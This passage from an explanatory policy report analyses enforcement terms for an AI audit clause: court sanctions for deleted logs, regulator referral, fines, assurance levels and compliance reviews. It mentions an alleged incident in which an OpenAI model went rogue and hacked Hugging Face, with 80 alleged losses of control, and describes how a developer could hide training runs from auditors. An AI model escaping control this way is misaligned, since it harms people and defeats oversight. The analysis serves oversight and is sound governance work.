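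An adverse inference is harder to get in court than under the draft clause. Rule 37(e) applies when a party permanently loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if it intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

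According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), Rule 37(e) relies on an existing duty to preserve information and does not create a new one. Many courts say that duty begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. The committee note, reprinted by EDRM, adds that a party that breaches a separate duty to keep records doesn't necessarily breach this one. A developer could therefore breach the audit clause by deleting a log in 2028 and face no sanction under the rule, because nobody expected a lawsuit then. The auditor's first written question should state that the auditor may sue, so that the developer can't later deny having expected a lawsuit.

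Even then, this penalty comes too late to prevent a 90-day delay. Its deterrent effect also depends on how much money is at stake in the lawsuit. If the auditor can claim only its fee, the developer might be willing to lose the case. A lawsuit by people the model had injured would be a much greater threat.

**Referral to a regulator** brings in someone with powers the auditor lacks. A state, for example, can subpoena records without a contract. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena before the state sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). However, the lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so even this fairly quick response would have missed the 90-day period.

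The fines would not deter this developer either. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted the 80 alleged losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. A court could count many more violations, but the total would reach $100 million only at 20,000 violations per defendant.

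California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025). The EU's maximum penalty is 3% of turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, which could exceed the gain.

California's other demands are more serious for OpenAI. The state wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

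The ban on new releases could cost the developer more than the daily payments, and developers would probably fight it harder than any other term. If a developer's next model would earn $2 million a day, the ban would cost it $180 million over a 90-day refusal. But a developer with no release planned would lose nothing, and the auditor would need a court to stop a developer that ignored the ban.

### Assurance levels and compliance reviews

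Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Training and compute records | Can it detect undisclosed training runs? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | The developer's statements about training | No | $300,000 to $600,000 |
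| AAL-2 | Several months | Samples of training logs, and compute allocation records | No | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic evidence | Most major ones | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, with inspections at short notice | Even fairly small ones | Several million dollars a year |

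The draft's routine access is close to AAL-2, at which auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 audit in 2027 could easily have missed the undeclared model. The draft lets the auditor return when new evidence appears, and it sets deadlines and provides a source of funding. It also grants some of AAL-3's power to examine any system, but only for one question at a time.

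AAL-3 has three protections that the draft lacks: auditors monitor the company continuously, someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body can inspect their work. AAL-4 adds several independently chosen audit teams and rewards for insiders who reveal unaccounted-for computing power. A reward might have persuaded the finance employee to come forward in 2027.

The third-party compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose have a different purpose, which is to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In their minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the developer announces only that the review took place. A reviewer working from those documents would not have seen the scheduler entries.

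Their comprehensive review takes place every 12 months, adds technical experts and can include system logs. It might have found the undeclared jobs, but these would have counted as a breach only if the developer's framework covered models used internally. The review could also delay certain releases or development work until the developer complied in key areas. The draft's release ban is a narrower form of this restriction.

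Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews and low on AI expertise. They rate AI evaluation firms the other way round. Resolving the chip-hour dispute takes both. An accountant can match 40 million chip-hours to invoices, but probably wouldn't recognise a training run among jobs named "evaluation".

A developer's internal auditors could find a gap like this sooner because they work there all year. Gomez and colleagues describe them as reporting directly to the board and having access that is meant to be unrestricted. Internal auditors would be well placed to prepare the developer's ten-day explanation, which would also bring the gap to the board's attention. But they are less independent than an outside auditor, and they would be of little help if the board already knew about the hidden model.

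Unlike the draft, compliance reviews also cover whether the developer carries out the safety measures it has promised. Under the draft, a developer could account for every chip-hour and still release a dangerous model.

An auditor negotiating alone would struggle to get a developer to sign all of this. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules. The auditor would probably have to give up the release ban, the deposit and the long survival period first. Auditors would have a better chance if they all insisted on the same terms. They could start from AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that Brundage and colleagues recommend. It covers the evaluator's independence and any limits on access and publication.
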